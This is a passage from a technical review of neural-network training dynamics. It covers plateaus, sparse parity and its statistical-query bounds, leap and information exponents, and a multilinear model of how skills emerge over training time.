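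A staircase could still arise after that first escape. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) sets out a theory of two-layer networks in which units near zero evolve independently until one becomes active. The active units then lower the loss together, and the error they leave determines which unit activates next.

The derivation of the power law in time therefore assumes that the importance and speed of the modes follow power laws, and whether this holds for real data and networks is an open question. The result also describes the loss within one training run. Ziyin and colleagues do not address how the final loss depends on model size, so their exponent is not comparable to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured across models.

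### How far the approximation holds

In their main test, Ziyin and colleagues compared four types of layer with their quadratic forms: a two-layer perceptron, a convolutional layer, full multi-head attention, and attention with only the query and key weights trained. They trained each pair with ordinary gradient descent, with momentum (which carries over part of the previous step), and with Adam (which adapts the step size for each weight). With starting weights of about 0.01, the two curves were almost identical in every combination, even though the theory does not cover Adam, but at 0.2 they visibly separated.

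This difference comes from the size of the signals. The perceptron in the test had 20 inputs. If each input has a typical size of 1, weights of 0.01 give a hidden unit a weighted sum of about 0.045, where tanh deviates from a straight line by less than 0.1%. Weights of 0.2 give a sum of about 0.9, where tanh deviates by about 20%.

The test was also favourable because a quadratic form had generated the target. When an ordinary tanh network with larger weights generated the target in another experiment, the perceptron matched its quadratic form for only the first 100 of 2,000 steps, even though its weights started at just 0.001. On the task of telling odd from even handwritten digits, however, the curves stayed together throughout. The quadratic form is therefore a better guide to how a layer leaves its starting point than to what it learns afterwards, because the weights grow in the process.

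Stacking layers multiplies more small weights together, which is why the leading term in Chen and Luo's transformer has three factors. For four-layer perceptrons and two-layer attention models with small starting weights, two stacked quadratic forms reproduced training well, but a single one did not. Most transformers also contain normalization layers, which need separate treatment because they rescale signals to a standard size, so signals may not be small even when the weights are.

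Ziyin and colleagues also saw plateaus that the quadratic form does not explain, which they attribute to terms with three or more weights. Some tasks require such terms. For example, a perceptron's quadratic form is linear in the inputs, so it cannot represent the product of two random bits, and every growth rate *g*ₖ is zero on that task.

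## Sparse parity, where no single input helps alone

The product of two random bits is the smallest case of *sparse parity*. In general, each input is a list of *n* independent bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the *label*, or right answer, is the product of *k* of them. The label is −1 if an odd number of these relevant bits are −1, and +1 otherwise. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the task to finding which *k* of *n* switches control a light bulb, when flipping any one of the *k* always changes the light. Researchers use sparse parity to model a single hard skill, and mix many such tasks in one dataset to model many skills.

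A typical example has 3 relevant bits among 50, which leaves 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 candidate sets.

### A nearly correct guess does no better than a random one

Suppose the relevant bits are 3, 17 and 41, and a learner guesses 3, 17 and 20. To compare the guess with the label, multiply the two products together. Bits 3 and 17 each appear twice and cancel, which leaves bit 41 times bit 20. These bits are independent, so the result averages zero and the guess predicts the label correctly exactly half the time. A guess with no correct bits does equally well. The same cancellation happens for a guess of any size:

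average of (label × product of the guessed bits) = 1 if the guess is exactly the relevant set, and 0 otherwise

Correlations with the label therefore give no sign of whether a learner is getting closer to the correct set of three bits. The correlation is the same for all 19,599 wrong sets of three, each individual bit, and each pair.

The examples contain enough information. Each one rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so after 20 examples the chance that any wrong set of three still fits is below 2%. The difficulty is the computation needed to find the right set. A computer can check all 19,600 sets of three in an instant, but with 10 relevant bits among 100 there are about 17 trillion possible sets.

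### The Fourier gap

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that the gradient of a single neuron contains a weak signal from each relevant bit. Gradient descent follows this signal rather than checking whole sets of bits.

A ReLU neuron with 50 weights of 1 and a bias of −1 is active when its inputs add up to more than 1. If the loss is −*y* times the neuron's output, where *y* is the label, a gradient step changes the weight on bit *xᵢ* in proportion to the average of *y·xᵢ*, with examples that leave the neuron inactive counted as zero.

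If *xᵢ* is relevant, it appears twice in *y·xᵢ* and cancels, leaving the product of the other two relevant bits. If it is irrelevant, *y·xᵢ* is a product of four bits. The neuron is active only when the +1s outnumber the −1s, and in those cases any two bits agree about 50.13% of the time. The average for a relevant bit is therefore about +0.0011. For an irrelevant bit it is about −0.00007, roughly 16 times smaller in magnitude.

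Averages of this kind are the Fourier coefficients of the neuron's on–off pattern, so Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between them the *Fourier gap*. If a gradient estimate is accurate to within half the gap, its *k* largest entries belong to exactly the *k* relevant bits. For even *k*, and *n* at least 4*k*, they proved that the majority function (+1 if most inputs are +1, and −1 otherwise) has a gap of at least

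0.03 (n − 1)^(−(k−1)/2)

This function describes when a neuron with equal weights and no bias is active. For odd *k*, networks need biases to break the symmetry between an input and its opposite, so the neuron above has a bias.

The random error in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so identifying the relevant bits from the initial gradient takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Each extra relevant bit multiplies that number by roughly n. In the 3-of-50 case, the random error in one entry falls to the size of the signal only after about 340,000 examples, although 20 are enough in principle to identify the answer.

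Training can spread these examples over many steps. While the weights stay close to their starting values, the signal pushes each relevant weight the same way at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps. The noise pushes in random directions, so its effect grows only with the square root of the number of steps, and the relevant weights eventually stand out. In some networks the gap itself grew during training, which the theory does not explain.

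### Hidden progress in theory and experiment

For even *k*, Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the task with a width that depends on *k* but not on *n*, if each step averages over roughly n^k examples. With batches this large, the first step reveals the relevant bits, and the remaining steps only train the output weights. The theorem confirms the source of the signal but does not cover ordinary training with small batches.

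To analyse the plateau, they turned to a network that multiplies *k* weighted sums. Each sum covers its own block of n/k inputs, and each block contains one relevant bit. With the same loss as before, the irrelevant weights have zero gradient on average, and each relevant weight *vᵢ* obeys

dvᵢ/dt = product of the other k − 1 relevant weights

This is the equation for a product of *k* factors, without the error term that eventually stops its growth. Here, though, the weights all start at 1 instead of a small value. The error stays near 50% because the irrelevant weights in each block together outweigh the relevant one until it grows to a size comparable to the square root of the block's length. For *k* of 3 or more, the share of training time with error above 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get longer, and it is about 91% with three blocks of 1,000 inputs. Barak and colleagues proved that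 this network needs at most about (n/k)^(2k−1) steps when trained on random batches of any size.

Their experiments covered many more kinds of network: two-layer perceptrons with ReLU or polynomial units, single neurons with wave-shaped activation functions, and networks that multiply weighted sums. With 2, 3 or 4 relevant bits among 10, 20 or 30, all 15 main configurations learned the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 runs at the best of four learning rates. This held for every batch size from 1 to 1,024, three loss functions and three kinds of random initialization. Small transformers, and perceptrons barely wide enough to represent the answer, needed batches of at least 16.

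The number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the network. The growth became steeper for larger *n*. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift too far from their starting point before the network has trained on enough data to identify the relevant bits.

Almost all the networks showed a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error. The timing of success contradicts the idea that training wanders at random until it finds the right bits. Random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs finished far ahead of the typical time. Runs that shared their starting weights but saw different examples finished at similar times. Random search should also speed up in proportion to the number of neurons searching in parallel, but in tests with up to three million neurons, widening the network soon stopped shortening training.

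Barak and colleagues also found that the largest distance any first-layer weight has moved from its starting value rises during the plateau. This rise is clearly distinguishable from the drift of weights trained on noise, and computing it doesn't require knowing which bits are relevant. Plots of individual weights show why this progress doesn't appear in the loss. The relevant weights grow throughout, but the loss falls visibly only once they are larger than all the others.

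In another experiment, the layers depended on each other. A network with two hidden layers of squaring units can compute a 4-bit parity as a product of two 2-bit products. If the first layer trains alone, its average gradient is exactly zero, because a squared sum has no correlation with a product of four random bits. The first layer gets a signal only through the second. When Barak and colleagues trained the layers together, every run succeeded within 20,000 steps.

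### What the statistical-query bound rules out

A *statistical-query* learner requests the average of some function over the data, without seeing individual examples, and receives an answer that may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent with noisy gradients fits this description because every gradient entry is such an average. Different parities are uncorrelated, so a single query can help to distinguish only about 1/τ² candidate sets. The number of queries divided by τ² must therefore be at least of order n^k, whatever the architecture.

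The bound does not make parity hard for every algorithm. If each bit is written as 0 or 1 and the labels contain no errors, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns mark which bits are relevant. Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves the system from about *n* examples in about *n*³ operations. For 50 bits that is about 125,000 operations, whatever *k* is. Barak and colleagues also cite earlier work in which gradient descent itself solves parity, given very accurate gradients and a purpose-built architecture.

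Simple elimination fails when some labels are wrong, because combining equations compounds their errors. Neural networks tolerate wrong labels much better. Some of Barak and colleagues' perceptrons learned the 3-of-50 task even with 49% of the labels flipped at random, which is good evidence that they were not using a hidden form of elimination.

Whether *any* efficient algorithm can learn sparse parity from noisy labels is a separate question. Under a 2003 conjecture, the time must grow as n^(ck) for some constant *c*, even if wrong labels are rare, and several cryptographic schemes rely on this. A new algorithm could refute the conjecture, but faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, do not do so directly. The obvious translation of sparse parity into 3-SAT has at least one variable per input bit, and for small *k* it is already quicker to try every set. No 3-SAT algorithm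 can overturn the statistical-query bound, because its proof only counts correlations and does not depend on P versus NP or the difficulty of 3-SAT.

For gradient training, the upper and lower bounds on the number of queries now nearly match. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) analysed a two-layer network whose units raise their input to the power *k*. Training uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores entries below a threshold, which filters out most of the noise from irrelevant bits. They proved that about n^(k−1) examples are enough. Each example supplies a gradient value for every input of every neuron, so the total is about n^k queries, which is the minimum up to logarithmic factors. The proof relies on an unusual network, with units tailored to *k* and fixed output weights.

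| | Cost, ignoring constants and logarithms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that identify the bits in principle | k log n | proved |
| Gaussian elimination, correct labels | n³ operations | proved |
| Any statistical-query learner, constant tolerance | at least n^k queries | proved |
| Sign-based training, Kou and colleagues | n^(k−1) examples | proved for a special network |
| Two-layer ReLU network, Barak and colleagues | n^(k+1) examples | proved for even k and large batches |
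| Ordinary training with small batches | n^(αk) steps | measured for small n |
| Any algorithm, noisy labels | at least n^(ck) steps | conjectured |

### Trading data, width, steps and luck

Edelman and colleagues turned the lower bound into a budget. Let a network have *r* weights and train for *T* steps, with gradients accurate to within τ, and let δ be a probability of success. If

rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½ × (number of candidate sets)

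then for at least one parity, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weights contain no information about the target during all *T* steps. An accuracy of τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the left side combines model size, training time, data and luck. A shortage of one can be made up with more of another.

For 3 relevant bits among 50, the right side is only 9,800, and a network with 10,000 weights exceeds it in one step. The bound matters in larger cases. With 10 relevant bits among 100, an accuracy of 0.01 and δ = ½, it rules out any progress by a network with a million weights for about the first 430 steps.

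Edelman and colleagues also showed how extra width can reduce the number of examples needed. If each neuron starts with weights on only *s* randomly chosen inputs, a neuron whose inputs include all the relevant bits has fewer irrelevant ones to rule out, and needs about s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1). With *s* = 10 in the 3-of-50 case, about one neuron in 163 has all three relevant bits among its inputs, and it needs roughly 25 times less data. A network of 1,000 neurons would contain about six of them. The formal theorem applies to even *k*. At one extreme, where *s* is a fixed fraction of *n*, the width need not grow with *n*, but the number of examples grows as n^(k+1). At the other, where *s* is constant, about n² log n examples are enough, but the width grows as n^k.

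They then trained about 200,000 networks, with widths from 10 to 100,000 neurons and fixed datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps. This is compatible with Barak and colleagues' finding that extra width soon stops saving time, because their networks received fresh examples at every step and so never ran short of data. Starting each neuron with two inputs worked best. In some narrower networks, a larger dataset lowered the success rate or slowed training.

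In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) argue that a network's useful width depends on the diversity of its neurons, since many neurons that compute nearly the same function add little. For sparse parity, in an idealised model of training, they found that this effective width multiplied by the number of examples must reach about n^(k−1). Once the network has found the relevant bits, it needs only a number of neurons proportional to *k* to represent the answer, so much of the width is useful only for finding it.

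More data does not always shorten training either. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained perceptrons and transformers on parities in which about half the bits were relevant. The perceptrons improved steadily with more data. Transformers trained for a fixed number of steps could end up less accurate when given more distinct examples. Their accuracy on the training examples was also low, so the cause was slow learning rather than overfitting. Training for more steps on larger datasets weakened the effect but did not remove it.

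All these results assume independent input bits, which is unrealistic for images or text. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, studied inputs that are noisy copies of a few hidden bits, which determine the label. If the copies are informative enough, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of log *n*, even when the label is a parity of the hidden bits. The n^k scaling is therefore a poor guide to how long a network takes to learn a combination of features in natural data, where many inputs may carry the same information.

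### A weak signal is different from small weights

The plateaus of sparse parity and the two-weight network look alike but have different causes. The two-weight network plateaus only because its weights start small, so larger starting weights remove the plateau, while more accurate gradients do not. In the parity neuron, multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten leaves the on–off pattern unchanged, so the relevant entries of the gradient are still 0.0011. More accurate gradients do help the parity neuron, and one step with an exact gradient would reveal the relevant bits.

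The two causes can also occur together. In Barak and colleagues' block network, the error stays flat even under exact gradient flow, because each relevant weight can grow quickly only after the others have grown. A weak signal does not always produce a plateau, however. When wide perceptrons with units that raise their input to the power *k* were trained with large batches, the error fell steadily from the start. Large batches did not have this effect on ReLU networks, and Barak and colleagues do not explain why.

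Recent theorems show that a network can also learn which inputs matter during a plateau caused by small weights. *Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, 2026) analysed two-layer ReLU networks with small random starting weights, Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on a few hidden directions in the input space. While the loss stays close to its starting value of about 1, the network's output comes to depend on almost exactly the right directions. Refitting only the output weights at that point would reduce the error by at least 0.399 more than refitting them at the start. The network's own loss falls later in the run. The proof assumes exact gradients and extremely small starting weights, and gives no practical estimate of how much data is needed. In an experiment with a target outside the theorem, the average alignment with the right directions rose from 0.028 to 0.986 (out of 1) within 200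 steps, again with almost no change in the loss.

The optimiser can separate the two kinds of progress further. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) studied an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser whose step length does not shrink with the gradient. He proved that, in an infinitely wide network with small, fixed output weights, training can recover the relevant directions exactly before the loss has changed by more than 1%. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) derives a threshold for how much data such learning takes in two-layer networks, expressed as the number of examples per input dimension. Training first follows directions with a large gradient, and once the gradient has become small, it follows directions in which the loss curves downwards.

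A third kind of plateau comes after a network has fitted its training examples. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks to add numbers modulo 31. Over 7,500 steps, the training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen examples rose from zero to above 90%. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, found the same gradual improvement on several tasks where test accuracy jumped suddenly, including a parity of 3 bits among 40. The hidden features kept improving while the final layer stayed fitted to the training examples.

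These plateaus have different remedies, and a flat loss curve alone is not enough to tell them apart. Refitting the output weights shows whether useful features already exist, and using larger batches shows whether gradient noise is hiding the signal. For parity, changing the target would also help. If the label depended partly on bit 3 alone, or on bits 3 and 17 together, the network could learn that simpler dependence first.

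## How intermediate steps in a target shorten the plateau

Sparse parity is hard because its label has no simpler part that a network could learn first. To see how much such parts help, let the relevant bits be the first three of *n*, and compare two targets:

lone parity: y = x₁x₂x₃

staircase: y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) point out in *The merged-staircase property* that linear methods, which fit a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, need on the order of n³ examples to learn either the staircase or the lone parity. A neural network can learn the staircase, but not the lone parity, from a number of examples proportional to *n*.

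### How each term helps the next

Multiplying the staircase label by x₁ gives 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which averages 1. Multiplying it by x₂ or x₃ gives products that all average zero, so at the start bit 1 is the only bit that correlates with the label. In the ReLU neuron from the parity calculation, with 50 equal weights, the gradient entry for bit 1 is about 0.50, compared with 0.0011 for the lone parity. The random error in this entry falls to the size of the signal after about five examples, compared with 340,000 for the lone parity.

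Bits 2 and 3 get their signal through the neuron's nonlinearity. Take a hidden neuron with a smooth function φ and weights u₁, u₂ and u₃ on the three bits. While the network's output is small, each weight uᵢ grows in proportion to the average of

y · xᵢ · φ′(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃)

If all three weights are zero, the slope φ′ is the same for every example, and only u₁ moves. Once u₁ has grown, the slope contains a part proportional to u₁x₁. The signal for u₂ then includes the average of y·x₂·u₁x₁, which equals u₁ because the target contains the term x₁x₂. When u₂ has grown too, the slope also contains a part proportional to u₁u₂x₁x₂, and the term x₁x₂x₃ turns this into a signal for u₃. Without the constants, the early equations are

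du₁/dt = 1,  du₂/dt = u₁,  du₃/dt = u₁u₂

The solutions starting from zero are t, t²/2 and t⁴/8. Abbe and colleagues proved that the weights grow at these orders when only the first layer trains, starting from zero.

For the lone parity, each weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, so weights that start at zero never move. If they start at 0.01, they reach 1 at about t = 99. The slowest weight of the staircase reaches 1 at about t = 1.7, even starting from zero. This comparison assumes exact gradients, and noise widens the gap.

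The staircase can remove visible plateaus. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) trained a two-layer network with 1,000 sigmoid units on this target with 50 input bits. The first-layer weights singled out the three relevant bits in fewer than 5,000 steps of 100 examples each, with no plateau.

### The merged-staircase property and the leap

Every function of ±1 bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of distinct bits. A target has the *merged-staircase property* if its products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. The staircase has this property because x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ each introduce one bit, but the lone parity does not, because its only product introduces three. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ also has the property, even though its products don't form a single chain.

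In 2022 Abbe and colleagues proved that this property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a two-layer network to learn a target from order *n* examples. The theorem applies to very wide networks that see each example once, and it assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as *n* grows. The property is not fully sufficient because some symmetric targets, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, are exceptions. Swapping bit 1 with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4 leaves this target unchanged, so the weights within each pair grow at the same rate and the network cannot distinguish x₁x₃ from x₂x₃. Random coefficients avoid such exceptions with probability one.

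The 2023 paper replaced this yes-or-no property with a number. Each ordering of the products has a largest number of new bits that any one product introduces, and the *leap* of the target is the smallest such maximum over all orderings. The staircase has leap 1 and the lone parity has leap 3. The mixed target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, because starting with x₁ leaves two new bits for the second product, while the reverse order introduces three at once.

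Abbe and colleagues conjectured that the number of training steps grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

n^max(leap − 1, 1)

| Target | Leap | Steps | Increase when *n* grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | n | 10 times |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | n | 10 times |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | n² | 100 times |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n² | 100 times |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁵ | 100,000 times |

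The targets in the last two rows differ by one term, and adding it cuts the exponent from 5 to 2. The mixed target fails the merged-staircase property, yet learning it takes only logarithmic factors longer than learning the staircase. After the network has learned x₁, the weights on bits 2 and 3 each grow at a rate proportional to the other, as in the two-weight network. They start at about 1/√n, so the length of the plateau grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

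The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose random starting weights favour no direction, trained on squared error with a fresh example at every step. The inputs are either uniform ±1 bits or independent Gaussian numbers. The target must depend on a fixed number of inputs, and the conjecture again allows rare exceptions.

Abbe and colleagues proved a narrower result for two-layer networks with smooth units. Their theorem is for Gaussian inputs, so it does not cover parities of ±1 bits. It also assumes that the layers train one after the other, that extra projection steps keep the weights bounded, and that the target is a sum of nested products in which every leap is at least 2. For ±1 bits, they proved that any algorithm that learns only from noisy correlations with the label needs at least order n^leap queries. This matches the conjectured total computation when the leap is at least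 2, since each step updates *n* weights per neuron.

Large leaps produce visible plateaus. Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on 100-bit inputs, with a target made of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits, so the successive leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The loss fell in four stages, which took roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps. The theory does not fully explain this result, because it predicts a separate plateau length for each leap only if the leaps increase and the step size changes between them, and the experiment used a constant step size.

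A network can also find the relevant inputs without fitting the target well. With 50 Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network quickly found the three inputs of the staircase but had trouble fitting its terms. A five-layer network fitted those terms better and sooner, and Abbe and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Targets that depend on one direction

The same calculation is simpler for a target that depends only on one weighted sum of the inputs. Let the *n* inputs be independent standard Gaussians, and let the label be y = f(θ·x), where θ is an unknown direction of length 1. A single neuron computes f(w·x), where w also has length 1. We measure its progress by the overlap m = w·θ, which is 1 when w = θ.

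Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, showed that the average squared error is then

constant − 2(c₁²m + c₂²m² + c₃²m³ + …)

Here cⱼ is the correlation of *f* with the *j*-th Hermite polynomial. Up to scaling, the first three of these polynomials are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and under a Gaussian distribution they are uncorrelated with each other. The *information exponent* *k* is the lowest power of *m* whose coefficient is not zero. While *m* is small, that term dominates, and gradient descent on the error gives

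dm/dt ≈ C·m^(k−1), with C = 2k·cₖ²

This is also the equation for one weight in a product of *k* equal weights. The overlap of two random directions is about 1/√*n*, so high dimension has the same effect as small starting weights. With *n* = 10,000, the overlap starts near 0.01, so the wait is close to that for a product of weights that start at 0.01, where the number of factors equals the exponent. The time to go from an overlap of 0.01 to one near 1 does not depend on *n*.

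Noise makes the early search phase even longer. Suppose training takes M steps of size η, each on a fresh example. For an exponent k of 3 or more, the signal needs a total time ηM of about n^((k−2)/2). The noise adds up to about η√M, and this must stay below the starting overlap of n^(−1/2). Dividing the first condition by the second gives √M ≥ n^((k−1)/2), so M must be at least about n^(k−1).

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the search takes about *n* examples for exponent 1, *n* log *n* for exponent 2 and *n*^(*k*−1) for higher exponents *k*, up to logarithmic factors. The later *descent phase* takes only about *n* examples in every case. For large *n*, the search therefore uses almost all the data when the exponent is 2 or more. The ratio of search to descent grows only like log *n* at exponent 2, which is about 8 for *n* = 3,000, but like *n* at exponent 3.

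A small change in *f* can change the exponent. For example, subtracting 3z from z³ cancels the linear correlation and raises the exponent from 1 to 3. Ben Arous and colleagues trained a neuron with 3,000 inputs on z³ − 3z, using random starts and up to 90 million examples, and the search used nearly all the data. When they started the neuron at an overlap of 0.5, it converged quickly within runs of 1.5 million examples. Many common functions, including ReLU and the sigmoid, have exponent 1, so they need no long search.

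For a single Hermite polynomial, the leap equals the information exponent. Unlike the information exponent, the leap also covers later stages of training, when the network has found some of the directions it needs but not all of them.

### What changes when examples repeat

These sample requirements apply to one pass over fresh data with plain correlation updates. While the output is small, the gradient from a fresh example is proportional to y·φ′(w·x)·x, so the label enters only as a multiplier. Training that uses the label in other ways can learn from far fewer examples.

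Reusing an example is enough to do this. The first update moves *w* by an amount proportional to y·x. When the same example comes back, the neuron's input w·x has shifted by an amount that depends on *y*, so the slope φ′ also depends on *y*, and the second update contains terms in y² and y³. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is zero, but the average of y³·z is 324, so the cubic term points towards the hidden direction.

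Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two steps on the same batch can be enough for the first layer to overlap with every direction that correlates with some polynomial of the label. This overlap does not vanish as *n* grows. The result assumes Gaussian inputs, a batch size proportional to *n*, and fixed output weights. It disproved a conjecture from the 2023 leap paper that repeated data could reduce the number of examples only to about n^max(leap/2, 1).

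In simulations with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples, a single ReLU neuron found the direction behind z³ − 3z in two steps on a repeated batch. With a fresh batch at each step, it learned nothing. Both methods failed on the fourth Hermite polynomial. That function is even (it has the same value at z and −z), so no transformation of the label can correlate with z. Dandi and colleagues proved that no fixed number of steps is enough to find such directions, although longer training may still find them.

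Transforming the label does not help with a single parity either. The label y is always +1 or −1, so any function of it can be written as a + by, which adds no information. The statistical-query bound for sparse parity therefore still applies. In the mixed target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, squaring the label gives 2 + 2x₂x₃, where bits 2 and 3 still appear only as a product.

For targets that depend on one direction, a different number, the *generative exponent* *s*, now describes the difficulty. It is the lowest degree at which *some* transformation of the label correlates with a Hermite polynomial of the hidden direction. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, credit the concept to Damian and colleagues (2024), who also showed that statistical-query algorithms need at least about n^max(s/2, 1) examples. The generative exponent is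 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials. In studies by Lee and colleagues (2024) and Arnaboldi and colleagues (2024), neural networks learned polynomials from roughly *n* examples.

Smoothing the loss surface can also reduce the number of examples needed, without reusing any. In 2023 Damian and colleagues used it to reduce that number from about n^(k−1) to about n^(k/2), where n is the number of inputs and k is an information exponent above 2. For z³ − 3z with 1,000 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, plain one-pass training needs about a million examples, smoothing about 32,000 and reuse about 1,000.

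Chen and colleagues closed the remaining gap for generative exponents of 3 and above with a gradient-based training method for two-layer networks. For every generative exponent *s*, it needs only n^max(s/2, 1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The method perturbs the weights in a problem-specific way, so the result shows what gradient training can achieve rather than what ordinary training does. When they tested it on z²·exp(−z²), which has generative exponent 4, the number of examples needed grew roughly as n², as predicted. The function's information exponent is also 4, so plain one-pass training would need about n³.

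### Curricula and easier examples

A *curriculum* presents easier material before harder material. Abbe and colleagues describe training on a staircase as an adaptive curriculum, because the network itself learns the easy terms first and uses them to find the hard ones. To measure the effect of one easy term, they trained five-layer networks with 500 Gaussian inputs. Training got stuck on a plateau when the target was z³ − 3z alone, but not when they added *z* to it.

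Choosing easier *examples* can produce the missing terms without changing the rule that determines the label. Suppose each bit is +1 three-quarters of the time, so that it averages ½, and write xᵢ = ½ + cᵢ, where cᵢ averages zero. The lone parity becomes

x₁x₂x₃ = ⅛ + ¼(c₁ + c₂ + c₃) + ½(c₁c₂ + c₁c₃ + c₂c₃) + c₁c₂c₃

In terms of the cᵢ, this target has leap 1. Each relevant bit now has a correlation with the label that does not shrink as *n* grows. A curriculum can use such biased examples until the relevant weights stand out, then switch to uniform bits. The statistical-query bound does not rule this out, because it assumes uniform bits. Paren cites a 2020 result by Daniely and Malach that networks trained by gradient descent can learn parities from non-uniform inputs to which the bound does not apply.

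Repeating a small set of ordinary examples is a different intervention. It helped Paren's transformers within a fixed number of training steps, even on parity. Transforming the label cannot explain this benefit, because a parity label has only two values.

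## A solvable model of when skills appear in time, data and model size

*Multitask sparse parity* combines many parity tasks in one dataset. In a staircase target, learning the easy terms helps a network find the hard ones, but here solving one task doesn't help it find the relevant bits of another. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multitask sparse parity to illustrate a theory in which networks acquire knowledge in discrete units called quanta.

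Each input consists of control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and it marks which parity the network has to compute. The task bits are random, and each task has its own small set of relevant ones. If the second control bit is on and the second task's relevant bits are 2 and 7, the label is the parity of task bits 2 and 7. Some tasks are much more common than others. The *k*-th most common has frequency

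pₖ = A·k^(−(α+1))

where *A* makes the frequencies add up to 1 and α sets how steeply they fall.

Michaud and colleagues trained perceptrons with one hidden layer on 500 such tasks, each with 3 relevant bits among 100. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each task. When they varied the amount of data or the number of hidden units instead, each task had a rough threshold below which the networks did not learn it. Their theory assumes such thresholds, with the same minimum number of examples and the same number of parameters for every skill. It also suggests that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. They did not derive any of this from how weights change during training. In 2024, Nam and colleagues supplied such a derivation for training time and extended the same model to data and model size.

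### Skills that never overlap

Nam and colleagues used five tasks with 3 relevant bits among 32. The correct output is +*S* or −*S*, and the loss is half the squared error. For each task they defined a *skill function* gₖ, which equals the parity (+1 or −1) when control bit *k* is on and 0 otherwise. Since only one control bit is on at a time, only one skill function is nonzero on any input. The target is *S* times the sum of the skill functions, and the model is

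f = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + … + a_N b_N g_N

The model contains the *N* most common skills, with two trainable weights for each. Nam and colleagues call it the *multilinear model* because its output is linear in each weight when the others are fixed. The skill functions already contain the relevant bits, so training only has to raise each product aₖbₖ to *S*.

On an example of the third skill, the error is (S − a₃b₃)g₃. Its square is (S − a₃b₃)², because g₃² is 1, and no other skill's weights appear in it. Averaging over all examples gives

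L = ½ Σₖ pₖ(S − aₖbₖ)²

which is a sum of separate two-weight losses. The gradient for a₃ depends only on a₃ and b₃, so each skill follows its own logistic curve, the same one as for any product of two small, equal weights.

With unlimited data, uncorrelated skill functions would be enough to keep the skills separate. Non-overlap is a stronger condition that also keeps them separate on every finite dataset, where pₖ is replaced by the share of training examples that belong to skill *k*.

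### Five skills in time

If all skills start at the same strength, they follow the same logistic curve, stretched in time in proportion to 1/pₖ. The takeoff time is therefore proportional to k^(α+1). With α = 0.6 and five skills, the most common skill accounts for 59% of the examples and the rarest for 4.5%. The fifth skill should take 5^1.6 ≈ 13 times as long to take off as the first.

A real network also has to discover which bits matter, which takes extra time. Nam and colleagues model this by multiplying every skill function by a constant between 0 and 1, which slows all the curves by the same factor. They trained a network on one skill alone, found that a 22-fold slowdown fitted its curve, and used the same factor for all five skills.

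If a single weight replaced each product aₖbₖ, takeoff times would still be proportional to 1/pₖ, so the thirteenfold delay is not evidence of feedback between weights. Feedback affects the shape of the curves, and therefore how much the skills overlap in time. With single weights that start at zero, every skill begins to improve immediately, and the fifth reaches 5% of its final strength slightly before the first reaches 50%.

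With products of small weights, the common skills appear at well-separated times. Nam and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05 and a target size of 5. With those values, the slowdown of 22 and a starting strength of 0.0001 for each skill, the first skill reaches 95% at about step 1,020, and the second doesn't reach 5% until about step 1,770. Nam and colleagues call this pattern *stage-like training*. In this example it ends by the fourth skill, because the frequencies of neighbouring skills get closer in relative terms. The fourth skill reaches 5% at about step 5,370, before the third reaches 95% at about step 5,930.

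### Examples and hidden units

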